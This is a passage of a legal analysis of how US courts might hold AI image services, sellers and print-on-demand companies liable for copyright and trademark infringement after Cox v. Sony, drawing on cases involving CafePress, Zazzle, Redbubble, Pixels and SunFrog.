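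Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* says Midjourney was following OpenAI's "successful strategy". OpenAI had asked for judgment on the news publishers' claim that it materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The publishers gave up the claim, so OpenAI succeeded without a ruling on whether *Cox* defeats such claims against a chatbot. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reports that Judge Stein then dismissed the claim with prejudice, which means the publishers can't bring it again. He also refused to let *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause to amend. Ziff Davis dropped its claim too, but it may sue again over newer models, including GPT-5,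 because the court had put that part of the claim on hold.

The publishers' retreat is a limited guide to claims against image services. A video service has an obvious reason to advertise with Spider-Man, while a chatbot company has little reason to advertise with other people's news articles. Studios are therefore more likely than publishers to find the kind of evidence that *Cox* still accepts.

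### Can an image model be tailored to infringement?

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors succeeded on this route at an early stage. They allege that NVIDIA gave customers scripts (small automated programs) for downloading The Pile, a large dataset that included about 196,640 books, and preparing it as training data. NVIDIA answered that the scripts belonged to a general toolkit for building language models, which it compared to Cox's internet service (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026).

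In May 2026 the judge considered the scripts on their own, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). The claim could continue because the plaintiffs had alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. The judge also accepted inducement without any advertising, since writing and distributing the code could itself encourage infringement.

A studio that wanted to use the same route against an image service would have to argue something like this:

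1. Subscribers use the service to make infringing pictures.
2. The service to examine is the image generator, or some part of it that a court can consider alone.
3. That generator or part has no substantial lawful use.
4. So the provider has tailored it to infringement.

Subscribers make infringing pictures, and few providers would deny it outright. But if the court examines the whole generator, the studio's argument that this knowledge makes the provider liable breaks down, because the same model also draws wedding invitations, landscapes and yellow bears. Showing that infringing pictures are very common doesn't help the studio, because the test is whether the product is capable of substantial lawful use. The appeals court in *Sony* had found that infringement was the Betamax's major or most conspicuous use, and Sony still won.

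The model's ability to draw Minions should not count as a separate service, though the studio might argue that it does. By that reasoning, any misuse of a general service could be called a service of its own, and Cox would have supplied a separate service for sharing Sony's songs. NVIDIA's scripts were different because NVIDIA had allegedly written them as distinct programs with one purpose. An image provider would come close to that if it built and offered an add-on trained only to draw Minions, or a menu button for putting them into any scene.

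Even then, the provider could argue that a Minion generator has lawful uses. It can produce parody and private fan art, some of it fair use, and private taping was enough to protect the maker of the Betamax from liability. It can also produce licensed pictures. Disney announced in December 2025 that OpenAI's video generator Sora would be allowed to generate some of its characters. Without a licence, though, a court might doubt that the generator's remaining lawful uses are substantial.

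Thomas remarked that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", and a studio could also argue that a developer who deliberately collected film stills as training data did tailor its service this way. But the remark is hard to reconcile with the definition Thomas gave two pages earlier, which depends on what a service can do, not on how its maker built it. Evidence that a developer sought out film stills would probably help the studios more in their direct infringement claim.

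### Ignored notices and missing filters

Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in Los Angeles let a contributory claim go forward on facts that look much like those in *Cox*. The photographer Michael Grecco's company alleged that it had sent Twitter takedown requests for 111 photographs and that Twitter had done nothing. Judge Frimpong applied the older test, reasoning that Twitter knew about the photographs and could have taken the simple measure of removing them. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* because Twitter took no action and had allegedly infringed wilfully.

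Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, finds this unconvincing because Cox also received a great many notices and, according to the music companies, took no action. He suspects that the judge had drafted most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. Frankfurt Kurnit is more sympathetic to the decision, arguing that Cox at least tried to discourage infringement and that the *Cox* ruling does not protect a platform that ignores notices about specific works.

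The contributory part of *Grecco* doesn't seem consistent with *Cox*. Judge Frimpong rejected inducement because failing to remove a photograph "does not speak to an objective to promote" infringement. Twitter also has lawful uses, so neither of the two routes to contributory liability applies. Frankfurt Kurnit's distinction relies too heavily on Cox's warnings. Thomas treated them as evidence that Cox had not encouraged infringement, but it doesn't follow that a company that gives no warnings has encouraged it.

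A better defence of *Grecco* would be that Twitter hosts the photographs and could have removed just those 111, whereas Cox could only cut off whole households. This difference is real and close to Ochoa's point about continuing services. But Thomas wrote about "the provider of a service" without exempting hosts, and he ruled out contributory liability that rests only on knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it.

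Judge Frimpong also let the claim of direct infringement continue, reasoning that Twitter actively displayed photographs it had refused to remove. *Cox* doesn't affect that theory because it concerns only contributory liability. Rub expected judges to work around *Cox* in this way, through related doctrines. Other judges may not follow. According to Goldman, a court in northern California rejected the argument in June 2026 that YouTube had acted with volition by refusing takedown requests. For an image service, a ruling like *Grecco* would matter mainly for pictures that stay in a public gallery after a complaint, because the service can't remove a picture that its model hasn't generated yet.

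The studios' grievance about generation is that providers could filter characters and don't. As an argument for inducement, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider knows that its model draws Minions.
2. It could block many of them.
3. It chooses not to.
4. Choosing not to is a way of encouraging users to make them.

Midjourney has known about the characters since at least Disney's letter of December 2024, and it accepts that it can moderate prompts. Filters miss a lot, but blocking the word "Minion" would stop some of the pictures. Companies will differ in how deliberately they choose not to block such prompts.

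A provider must now do more than fail to prevent infringement to be liable for contributing to it. A footnote in *Grokster* says a court can't find contributory infringement merely because a company took no affirmative steps to prevent it, and *Cox* quotes that footnote with approval. A provider that leaves characters unblocked because they sell subscriptions is therefore not liable on that basis alone, even though it is welcoming infringement in the everyday sense.

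A missing filter can still support a case when there is other evidence, as it did against Grokster. If MiniMax advertised with Spider-Man and then declined to block the name, a jury could reasonably see both decisions as parts of one plan. If a provider's developers instructed its prompt-rewriting system to prefer famous characters, so that "videogame, plumber" reached the model as "Mario", that active step would be far better evidence than a missing filter.

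*Cox* also makes it fairly easy for a provider to claim that it discourages infringement. The Court counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as discouragement, although Cox had terminated very few subscribers for infringement. An image service that warned its users and blocked the most obvious character names could make the same argument, even if its filter always let through descriptions such as "a yellow capsule-shaped creature with thick goggles".

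Knowledge still matters when the picture contains a logo. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer or distributor is responsible if it keeps supplying someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. That is nearly the test that *Cox* rejected for copyright. If a sportswear company told a provider that a particular subscriber was putting its logo on shirts for sale, the provider would take a greater risk by continuing to serve that subscriber than after a similar copyright letter about Minions. Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will use *Cox* to attack *Inwood* and that appeals courts will disagree about it. For now, providers have more reason to act on letters about logos than on copyright letters. Even the strictest image services in Sony AI's tests rarely refused to draw logos.

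### Control and profit

Vicarious liability began with employers, who are liable for what their employees do at work, and courts extended it to others who can supervise an infringer and profit directly from the infringement. It doesn't require knowledge, so even a provider that had never heard of the Minions could be liable. *Cox* did not formally change the doctrine, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to turn to it.

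Most courts, he writes, find enough control if the defendant can cut off the infringer's access. Napster could search its index for infringing recordings and bar the users who shared them, and the Ninth Circuit held that it might be vicariously liable for failing to do so. An image service has more control than Napster did, because its own computers receive the prompt and make the picture, and it can check both before the user sees the picture.

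NVIDIA's customers, by contrast, could run its scripts to fetch material from elsewhere. The judge in *Nazemian* dismissed the vicarious claim because the authors had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but allowed them to amend it. NVIDIA had no legal right or practical ability to stop customers from obtaining or using infringing material. The same distinction would probably separate a hosted image service from a company that publishes a model for anyone to download. Once people run the model on their own computers, its developer cannot see or refuse their prompts.

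The ability to filter prompts, even imperfectly, is therefore good evidence that a hosted service controls what it draws. It makes sense to limit liability to the pictures a provider is able to block. A provider that could easily block the prompt "a Minion waving" has control over that picture, but it may not have control over what "a silly mascot for a banana stall" produces unless it can also check finished pictures reliably. Providers would gain little by refusing to build filters, since they would still have some control through their ability to close accounts.

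Once a seller has downloaded an image, the provider can close her account, but it can't stop the shirt printing or take down her shop page. A studio would therefore have trouble holding the provider vicariously liable for her sales.

The safe harbour's control condition is worded almost the same as the test for vicarious liability, but courts read it more narrowly. They require "something more" than the power to remove material, because the safe harbour presupposes that hosts have that power. A service's moderation tools might therefore show control for vicarious liability without ending the safe harbour's protection for pictures it stores.

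Financial interest is the harder condition for studios to prove. In *Cox*, the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious liability verdict because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Subscribers with 20 or more notices did pay higher fees for more data, but the court gave this no weight because lawful streaming also uses a lot of data. Sony asked the Supreme Court to rule that profit from the business in which infringement happens is enough, but in June 2025 the Court declined to hear that part of the case.

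Midjourney charges between $10 and $120 a month, and subscribers who pay more can generate more pictures in less time. A subscriber who makes many pictures of Minions may therefore need a more expensive plan, but so may one who makes many landscapes. On the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, Midjourney earns its money from the volume of pictures, not from infringement. The studios would need to show that protected characters are a "draw", meaning that they attract customers or persuade them to pay more.

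Judges have differed on what a plaintiff must allege to show that infringement was a draw for customers. The judge in *Nazemian* rejected conclusory claims that access to The Pile attracted customers. In *Grecco*, it was enough to allege that the photographs had increased Twitter's traffic and revenue, without explaining how. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that a federal court dismissed every secondary claim, including the vicarious one, over 243 songs that Meta allegedly stored in its music libraries, but let the direct claim proceed. The music publishers suing Anthropic have dropped their vicarious claim but can bring it again. AI Musicpreneur, a music trade site, links this to *Cox*, though the difficulty of proving a draw may have mattered as much.

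Some California judges have also considered knowledge when deciding vicarious liability. In 2025 one dismissed Grecco's vicarious claim against TikTok because his company had not described its takedown notices in enough detail. In the Twitter case, the judge treated the notices as the source of Twitter's ability to supervise. Goldman criticises both rulings for merging the vicarious test with the contributory one. The rulings come from the same federal district as the Midjourney case, so Disney's letter of December 2024 might count for more there than it should under the doctrine.

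The studios' best evidence that the characters are a draw for subscribers will probably come from Midjourney's own records. The agreed sample of generation jobs should roughly indicate how often subscribers ask for each character, and billing records might show whether those subscribers joined or upgraded because of that character. Promotional pictures of the characters would also help, because a company that advertises with Spider-Man presumably believes he brings in customers. The same advertisement can therefore be evidence of both inducement and profit.

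## People and companies that print and sell the designs

The image service's part usually ends when the user receives the picture. The seller and the print company then copy the file, print it on clothing and ship the order, and US courts were ruling on such acts long before AI image generators existed. Print-on-demand companies have been defending infringement suits for well over a decade. The rulings conflict, mainly because judges disagree about when a company that arranges the printing counts as doing the printing itself.

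### What the seller does herself

The tool argument can't help the seller, because under it the person who directs the machine is the infringer. Even if a court rejects it and decides that the provider alone made the picture, she gains little, because she chose the picture, downloaded it, uploaded it to the print company, put it on her shop page and took the buyer's money. The button test from *ABKCO* protected a man who told an employee to digitise concert tapes, but the seller clicked "upload" herself, so it doesn't protect her.

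The seller orders the printing but doesn't run the press, so a court that applied the button test literally might hold that only the print company made the copy on the shirt. The seller would still be liable for the files, the shop page and the sale.

Who makes the sale depends on the business. If a designer runs her own shop and the print company only fulfils her orders, she distributes the shirts. On some marketplaces, the buyer pays the print company, which pays the designer a commission. She may not be the distributor in the strict sense there, but she still uploaded the design and offered it. Frankfurt Kurnit considers people who uploaded other people's photographs to the marketplace Pixels to sell prints "almost certainly" liable for direct infringement.

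Those people probably knew that the photographs weren't theirs. The seller may not have known about the Minion, but that makes no difference to liability. In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), the Second Circuit held the Hearst magazine company liable for publishing a story about the nurse Clara Barton, even though Hearst didn't know that the story's writer had copied from someone else's screenplay. Similarly, the seller took a work from a supplier in good faith and sold it.

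Her agreement with the image service doesn't change this. Providers commonly tell users that they own the output, but a provider can pass on only the rights it has, and it has no rights in the Minions.

Fair use might protect the seller if she had turned the character into something quite different. In *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* (2014), a Wisconsin shop put a photograph of the mayor of Madison on shirts that mocked him. The shop removed the background and turned his face lime green. The Seventh Circuit found fair use, partly because so little of the photographer's expression was left. A shirt with an ordinary, cheerful Minion keeps nearly everything that makes the character recognisable, and it competes with Universal's licensed shirts.

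### When only the model has seen the original

Copyright forbids copying, so two people who separately produce the same picture do not infringe each other's rights. Judge Learned Hand thought in 1936 that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", but by some magic composed it himself, would be an author. Lawyers call this defence independent creation, and it seems at first to suit a seller who typed a vague seven-word prompt with no character in mind.

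Copyright owners rarely have a witness to the copying, so they usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable chance to have seen it, and that the similarities are too close for coincidence. The defendant can respond with drafts, dated sketches or evidence that the design came from another source. Someone selling a Minion design would probably lose the argument over access, because courts infer access when a work has been distributed widely enough, and the Minions are very widely known in the US.

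Suppose instead that the picture shows the mascot of a small video game that she has never played. She can truthfully say that she had never seen the mascot, but this probably won't protect her if the model learned it from images of it. In that case the picture derives from the original through the training data, so she has sold an indirect copy, as Hearst did. Her not knowing about the mascot doesn't make the picture independent of it.

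She could argue that a model learns patterns from a very large number of pictures and doesn't pass images along, so perhaps it took only the idea of the mascot, which anyone may use. This argument is reasonable for some outputs, but comparing the two works already tests it. If the model had taken only the idea, the picture would lack the mascot's particular face, proportions and costume, and the two works would not be substantially similar. When the picture has those details and the training set contained the mascot, it is hard to see where else they came from.

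The defence should work if the mascot was not in the training data. Simple mascots look alike, and a generator could easily produce a round blue creature with dots for eyes by chance. In that case nobody copied anything, and neither the seller nor the provider has infringed.

The seller can plead independent creation fairly easily but will seldom be able to prove it. Her prompt history can show that she described nothing unique to the mascot, but not what the model was trained on. The provider, or the company that built its model, has that information. The studios suing Midjourney had a large legal budget, and it still took them more than a year to get an approved plan for inspecting its training data. A small shop would have to demand similar records from a company that isn't a party to the case, over shirts that may have earned a few hundred dollars.

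### The print company as a copy shop

Steven Gardner owned the copyright in four wildlife pictures. Users of CafePress uploaded copies of them, and CafePress printed them on goods such as wall clocks, throw pillows and journals. Sales came to about $6,000. Gardner sued CafePress, which argued that it was like Cablevision with its remote video recorder, because users chose the images and customers ordered the goods. Gardner compared CafePress to the Michigan copy shop whose employees had copied course readings for professors.

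In *Gardner v. Cafepress Inc. et al* (2014), Judge Gonzalo Curiel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California refused to give CafePress summary judgment on direct infringement. He accepted that uploading and ordering resembled the recorder cases, but found CafePress closer to a copy shop because it did a significant part of the work itself. Its employees, not its customers, operated the machines that made the goods, and it did not claim that its factory ran without people.

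Curiel said only that the evidence appeared to show some volitional conduct by CafePress, and he did not find that it had infringed. The reasoning still seems right, and it applies closely to the print company in the Minion example, whose staff load the shirt, run the press and pack the parcel. They act on a buyer's order, but so did the copy shop's staff.

A print company could try to avoid liability by automating its whole factory. That would strengthen its argument that the buyer makes the copies, because the buyer's click would start the printing much as a Cablevision customer's remote control started a recording. But Cablevision never handed anyone a physical object. The print company buys blank shirts, prints Minions on them and sends them to the public, so it would still have to explain why it isn't distributing copies.

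CafePress also failed to end Gardner's claim of vicarious infringement. Curiel thought CafePress had control over at least some of the infringing items because it made and shipped the goods. The profit condition depended on whether Gardner's pictures had drawn customers, which he left to a jury, noting that the draw need not be substantial. Print companies earn something on each infringing shirt, so they are more exposed to this kind of claim than an internet provider such as Cox, whose subscribers paid the same fee whatever they did online.

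### Why the safe harbour seldom covers printed goods

A print company that infringes directly might still avoid damages under section 512(c), the safe harbour for online services that store material for users. CafePress raised this defence before it made its argument about volition. In the earlier *Gardner v. Cafepress Inc. et al* order, from February 2014, Curiel agreed that CafePress had not known about the infringement. Gardner had sent no notice before suing, and CafePress disabled the first picture on the day it received the complaint. Curiel still refused to rule that the safe harbour applied.

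His main reason was the way CafePress sold the goods. Users could run their own shops on its site, but at least $5,536 of the sales went through the CafePress Marketplace, compared with about $77 through users' own shops. In the Marketplace, CafePress decided which designs to offer, could adjust them, set the retail price and paid the designer a commission of 5% to 10%. It also chose which products to list on Amazon and eBay. Curiel doubted that such a company was only a "service provider", or that the claim against it arose "by reason of the storage" of users' files, as the statute requires.

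Three years later a judge in Los Angeles went further in *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle* (2017). A publisher of paintings sued Zazzle, which lets users upload images, prints them on mugs, posters and shirts, and pays the uploader a royalty. The judge disagreed with Curiel on one point, holding that a company that provides online services is a service provider under the Act even if it also offers offline services. He also held that Zazzle lacked the necessary knowledge, even if the publisher had complained and supplied a catalogue of its images, because there was no evidence that Zazzle had known of a particular infringement and left it alone.

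Zazzle had no safe harbour for goods it had made and sold because it failed the condition about control and profit, but it could still claim one for images it had only displayed on its site. It didn't dispute that it profited directly from selling goods with the publisher's images, or that it priced, made, inspected, packed and delivered them. The judge wrote that Zazzle, unlike eBay or Amazon, "creates the products", so it could control their sale. Zazzle argued that production was effectively automatic once its content team had approved an order. The judge replied that this would at most show that Zazzle had chosen not to use its power to reject infringing products. A jury later found against Zazzle, and in 2019 an appeals court found its precautions so inadequate that it restored the jury's award for wilful infringement, according to Proskauer (2019).

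Some commentators have criticized the distinction between displaying and printing an image. Techdirt's *Court Says DMCA Safe Harbors Disappear Once Infringing Images Are Printed* calls it a double standard, since users supplied the image in both cases and there would be no infringement without the upload. Goldman (2017), in *DMCA Safe Harbor Doesn’t Protect Zazzle’s Printing of Physical Items*, complains that the judge seemed to require Zazzle to screen what it prints but not what it lists, without explaining the difference. He also thinks Zazzle's control over which shirts and mugs it stocked is irrelevant, because the infringement was in the picture.

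That last objection is a fair criticism of the judge's wording, which shifts from control over types of products to control over infringing ones, but it is weaker against the result. Zazzle had the picture before it printed the product and could have refused the order. Section 512(c) also covers material that "resides on a system or network", and a mug in a parcel doesn't. The Ninth Circuit reads the phrase "by reason of the storage" broadly, to cover some things a service could do only because a user had uploaded a file. If that reading had no limit, a company could run a factory printing pirated posters from users' uploads and pay no damages until somebody complained. Curiel similarly wrote that the provision doesn't let a service infringe directly just because users can upload what they like.

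RageOn, which also made and sold goods printed with users' designs, failed to qualify for the safe harbour too (Goldman, 2020, *Print-on-Demand Vendor Doesn't Qualify for DMCA Safe Harbor*). The print company in the Minion example would probably fail to qualify as well, unless it can show that it never handles the goods.

### Companies that send the printing out

Redbubble takes orders through its website and passes them to contractors that print and ship the goods, so it never handles the goods itself. Rulings on this arrangement are the most contradictory in the field, and some of them involve Redbubble.

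Goldman's *IP Lawsuits Against Print-on-Demand Vendors Continue to Vex the Courts* describes a January 2021 ruling by a federal judge in northern California on Atari's claims against Redbubble over designs that copied its games. The judge held that Redbubble did not directly infringe by displaying the designs on pictures of products, because users chose them and the website only displayed them. But a jury could find that Redbubble infringed by selling the goods, since it had built software to arrange each sale for its own benefit and controlled everything from manufacturing to returns. Its role resembled that of CafePress, except that Redbubble used contractors. The judge also denied Redbubble the safe harbour, because it modified users' files to show the designs on its own selection of products. A month later another California judge ruled for Pixels, which also used contractors, after a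 trial over photographs. Goldman finds the two rulings inconsistent.

In 2024, Redbubble defeated a copyright suit by Wallshoppe, a wallpaper company whose palm design had appeared on Redbubble's site. Wallshoppe had sent two notices giving the web addresses of three listings. It said the same sellers had at least 28 and 64 others but did not identify them. Redbubble removed the three. As Goldman (2024) explains in *DMCA 512(c) Helps Redbubble Defeats Copyright Lawsuit*, the judge held that Redbubble had no duty to look for the rest. Redbubble's software sent each order to an outside printer without involving its staff, so the company controlled its own service but not the infringement. Wallshoppe appealed.

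Zazzle's argument that its production was automatic failed, while Redbubble's succeeded, although a buyer would notice almost no difference between the two sites. The better reason for treating them differently is that Zazzle itself made the infringing copies, since who owns the press hardly seems important enough to matter this much. Redbubble did not make the copies, so the copyright owner must base a claim against it on some other act, most obviously the sale.

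In *Russell v. Walmart Inc* (2025), which did not involve printing, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that Walmart had directly infringed the copyright in Roxana Russell's sculptural lamps. An outside supplier, Sunsea, had listed copies of the lamps on Walmart's website and shipped them to buyers. Walmart said that it had only hosted the listings. But the listings described the lamps as sold and shipped by Walmart, buyers paid Walmart and sent returns to it, and under its contract Walmart took ownership once the carrier had the parcel.

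They overturned the finding on Russell's photographs in the listings. Sunsea had uploaded the photographs, Walmart's system had added the "sold and shipped" label automatically, and there was no evidence that Walmart's staff had chosen or approved the photographs. Judge Desai dissented on this part because Walmart employees could edit suppliers' listings and had the final say. In her *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Russell asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

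The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, but its test makes more sense than asking where the goods were printed. A marketplace that takes ownership of the Minion shirt and sells it in its own name is distributing it, whoever printed it. A marketplace that passes the buyer's money to a named seller has a much better argument that it isn't distributing the shirt. Courts drew the same distinction between goods and listing photographs in *Zazzle* and the Atari case, so the pattern is becoming fairly reliable, at least in California.

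Outsourcing also exposes the contractor to liability, because it runs the press. CafePress failed to get summary judgment on direct infringement for the same reason. The contractor has no website of users' files on which to base a safe harbour defence. Goldman (2024) warns in *Print-on-Demand Services Face More Legal Woes* that this risk could drive contractors out of the business and might make the marketplace secondarily liable for what they print. The risk of secondary liability has shrunk since *Cox*, because arranging lawful printing for millions of designs neither induces infringement nor amounts to a service tailored to it. The marketplace could still be vicariously liable, since it can cancel any order and takes a share of each sale.

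In March 2024, a federal judge in Michigan dismissed the illustrator Joseph Tomelleri's copyright claims against SunFrog over four drawings of fish. The judge required Tomelleri to show that SunFrog had copied "intentionally and knowingly", and thought that displaying a drawing did not suggest that SunFrog knew it was under copyright. Tomelleri had alleged that SunFrog marketed and sold the goods, but not that it designed, made or even selected them.

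Goldman's *Print-on-Demand Service Defeats Fish Illustrator's Copyright Claim* argues that the judge confused the defendant's act with its state of mind, because direct infringement doesn't require knowledge. That criticism is correct, and other print companies would be unwise to rely on the case. The ruling's other ground was a gap in the complaint, which a better-drafted complaint could fill, for example by alleging who ran the presses. The judge's court also has to follow the Sixth Circuit, which decided the Michigan copy shop case. SunFrog had already gone out of business, and Goldman suspects this made it easier to end a lawsuit that could no longer achieve much.

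### When the printer also generates the picture

Print companies have good reason to want generated designs. Printful, a large print company, tells sellers they can make money from AI art by putting it on mugs, tote bags and shirts, but advises anyone building a brand on such art to consult a lawyer. Some companies now also generate the images. Canva, a design service, generates images from prompts and prints customers' designs on clothing, and Printify has an image generator in its design tool.

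A company that prints and sells images from a generator on its site can't avoid liability for a shirt by showing that the user, who wrote the prompt, made the picture. The company still printed and sold the shirt, so the reasoning in *CafePress* applies just as it would to an uploaded file. Owning the generator, or building one into the site, also removes several arguments that an ordinary print company has.

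The company can no longer say that the customer brought the design. Print marketplaces such as Pixels usually require uploaders to promise that they own the rights in their images. That promise makes sense for a photographer, who knows whether she took the photograph, but it makes little sense for the seller with the yellow creature, who doesn't know what the model learned from. The company is in a better position to find out. Universal never agreed to the promise, so the promise doesn't limit what Universal can claim from the company.

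The company would also find it harder to keep the safe harbour for designs it only displays. *Zazzle* left this open partly because it wasn't clear that Zazzle could control the types of images users uploaded. A company that generates the images can block prompts and check results. If resizing a user's file for a mug defeated the safe harbour in the Atari case, producing the whole picture should too.

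A service that both generates and prints designs also has a record of the prompt. An ordinary print company may receive a file with a meaningless name, but this one may have a log showing that the seller typed "Minion". After *Cox*, the log alone wouldn't make the company a contributory infringer, but it would help a studio prove wilful infringement. The company could also refuse the prompt, the design or the order, which gives it the control over the shirts that vicarious liability requires and that an ordinary image provider lacks.

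Warnings to sellers may help a printing company defend itself against a claim that it induced infringement. The Supreme Court counted Cox's warnings in its favour. Printify's *How to avoid copyright infringement with t-shirts* (2026) tells sellers that a letter demanding they stop, or a lawsuit, can derail a new clothing line. Such warnings would help a company much less if its own sample designs included famous characters.

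Lawsuits over AI-made merchandise have been rarer than suits over image services. *Shein Lawsuit Alleges E-Commerce Giant Uses AI to Steal, Sell Copyrighted Designs* describes a class action that accuses the fast-fashion company Shein of systematic infringement. The suit alleges that Shein's systems track what shoppers look at elsewhere and duplicate other designers' work, which Shein then makes and sells. If the allegations are true, Shein would be the provider, manufacturer and seller, with no user to blame. Its only real arguments would be that its designs are not similar enough to infringe or that it created them independently.

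### Logos and names on the goods

A generated shirt might also carry a logo that the seller never requested, such as a sportswear mark on the creature's chest. The trademark owner can then sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and must show that the defendant used the mark in commerce and that buyers are likely to be confused about who made or approved the goods. The owner does not have to prove intent or knowledge. There is no volition test, although the "use" requirement serves some of the same purpose.

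The seller uses the mark when she sells the shirt, but she could argue that buyers see the image as decoration. In 2019 a judge ruled for Redbubble on this basis in a suit over the slogan "Lettuce Turnip the Beet", because people evidently wanted the shirts for the pun and not because of who made them. A well-known sportswear logo, though, is much more likely to suggest an official product.

It is harder to say whether the print company uses the mark. The best-known case is *Ohio State v. Redbubble* (2021), in which the university sued over shirts with its marks. The trial judge ruled for Redbubble because it was only a marketplace, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. As Goldman summarises the decision, companies that make infringing goods or sell them directly are liable, while an auction site like eBay that makes clear it is selling other people's goods is not. Redbubble's goods did not exist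 until someone ordered them through Redbubble, and they arrived in its packaging with its tags. The judges found this too much involvement for a passive marketplace, but they wanted more facts about its contracts, quality control and returns before deciding whether it was liable.

Goldman expects the distinction between passive and active companies to fail, because hardly any online business is passive and Amazon also ships other people's goods in its own boxes. He is right that a company could change its labels in a week. But labels matter more in trademark law than in copyright, because trademark law is about what buyers believe, and a shirt that arrives in a Redbubble bag with a Redbubble tag looks like Redbubble's shirt.

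A company that prints its own goods has an even weaker claim to be a marketplace. In *Harley-Davidson v. SunFrog* (2018), a federal judge in Wisconsin held SunFrog liable for user-designed shirts that carried Harley-Davidson's logos. SunFrog compared itself to eBay, but it printed and shipped the shirts. Goldman notes in *Zazzle Loses Copyright Jury Verdict, and That’s Bad News for Print-on-Demand Publishers* that an injunction in the case also covered "substantially similar" variations of the logos and phrases. He thinks image filters would have more trouble with such an order than with one about particular pictures. AI-generated logos would make this worse, because models often draw a logo slightly wrong, and a filter that looks for exact matches would miss it.

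Pixels uses contractors but has still faced trademark claims. Canvasfish, the company of fish painter Derek DeYoung, accused Pixels of selling prints and phone cases under his name with images that other people had uploaded. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan noted that his registered mark covers paintings and an online shop for artwork, clothing, phone cases and similar goods. In March 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the claims, including one for counterfeiting. Canvasfish had alleged that Pixels was involved in nearly every step of a sale, and the prints Canvasfish ordered came in a box with a label from Pixels' own site, FineArtAmerica.

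The judge also reasoned that Pixels had learned in 2022 that users were selling such goods and had not stopped later uploads, even if it removed the ones it knew about. Goldman objects that this would let a trademark owner make a website liable for every future use of the mark by sending a single letter. His worry is reasonable, but Canvasfish accused Pixels of selling the goods itself, and a direct seller can be liable for infringement without notice. The judge ruled before seeing any evidence, so the ruling may not survive a trial.

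In March 2026 Pixels.com failed to end a suit over prints of Michael Jordan trading cards. The trading-card company Upper Deck owns a trademark in the shape of the hologram it uses to show that its cards are genuine. In *The Upper Deck Company v. Pixels.com, LLC* (2026), the judge left for trial the question of whether Pixels controlled the making and selling of the prints enough to be liable under the Lanham Act. Goldman (2026), in *What Does a Hologram Trademark Signify When the Hologram Isn’t There?*, points out that Pixels' print cost $70, while the real card would sell for more than a million dollars. He thinks buyers can tell the print is a copy because the hologram is flat. The judge didn't address that argument, and found that five of the eight factors for judging confusion favoured Upper Deck.

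Pixels also relied on section 230, which the judge applied to Upper Deck's claims under California law. It protected Pixels from claims about advertising the prints and letting people search for them, but not from claims about having them made and sold, for example by hiring printers and shippers and handling returns. If a seller generated a picture of Jordan and put it on shirts, section 230 would therefore give her print marketplace little protection once it filled an order.

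If a court decides that a marketplace doesn't use the mark itself, the owner has to show contributory infringement. The clothing company Brandy Melville (Y.Y.G.M. in the case name) made this claim against Redbubble after finding its marks on users' designs. It won before a jury, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back. The judges held that Redbubble was liable only if it had known of specific infringers or specific instances of infringement, or had deliberately avoided learning of them. Knowing that counterfeits were common on the site was not enough. The ruling narrows "reason to know" in *Inwood*. Two years earlier, the judge in the Atari case had used a looser standard, which general knowledge could satisfy.

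A letter telling Redbubble that its site is full of fake hearts and lightning bolts would therefore achieve little in California compared with a list of web addresses or the names of repeat offenders. None of this protects a company that a court treats as the seller, so most of the argument in these cases is about whether the company counts as the seller.

| Company | Who prints | Copyright | Trademark |
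|---|---|---|---|
| SunFrog | SunFrog | Won dismissal against Tomelleri, 2024 | Lost to Harley-Davidson, 2018 |
| Redbubble | Contractors | Kept the safe harbour against Wallshoppe, 2024 | Lost its early win over Ohio State, 2021; got Brandy Melville's verdict sent back, 2023 |
| Pixels | Contractors | Won a trial over photographs, 2021 | Failed to get Canvasfish's claims dismissed, 2024; faces trial against Upper Deck, 2026 |

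Goldman suggests that trademark claims against print companies may be stronger than copyright claims, because trademark law has no volition requirement and no equivalent of the safe harbour. The cases against SunFrog and Pixels fit this view, while those against Redbubble are more mixed. Crowell & Moring's *Trademark* (2022) predicted that conflicting decisions about Redbubble would lead to more litigation, and that seems to have happened.

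### The innocent printer

Trademark law gives printers one protection that copyright law lacks. Under section 32(2)(A) of the Lanham Act, if a defendant is "engaged solely in the business of printing" the mark for others and infringed innocently, the owner can get an injunction against future printing but not damages or profits.

The rule suits a company that prints shops' files for a fee and ships the products under the shop's name. If the seller's creature had a sportswear logo on its chest and nobody at the company recognised it, the logo's owner could stop the printing but could seek money only from the seller. The company would still be fully liable to Universal for the Minion, even if it had acted innocently, because the Copyright Act has no such rule.

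The word "solely" excludes many print-on-demand companies. Zazzle and CafePress set prices, ran marketplaces and sold to the public, so they were retailers as well as printers. Redbubble doesn't print at all. A company that generates the design for the customer would also have trouble qualifying, because it both supplies and prints the logo.

A printer can also stop qualifying as innocent. The Fifth Circuit treated innocence as a question of whether the defendant acted reasonably, in a case about a telephone directory that kept printing a business's name after the mark's owner complained. A printer that keeps using a logo after receiving a letter about it would probably lose the protection for later shirts.

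The next paragraph of the Act gives innocent publishers of newspapers, magazines and electronic communications that carry infringing advertisements nearly the same protection as innocent printers. A print company that advertises the seller's shirt on its own website could expect little protection from either paragraph, because it would be advertising goods that it sells itself.

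## What checking designs before printing changes

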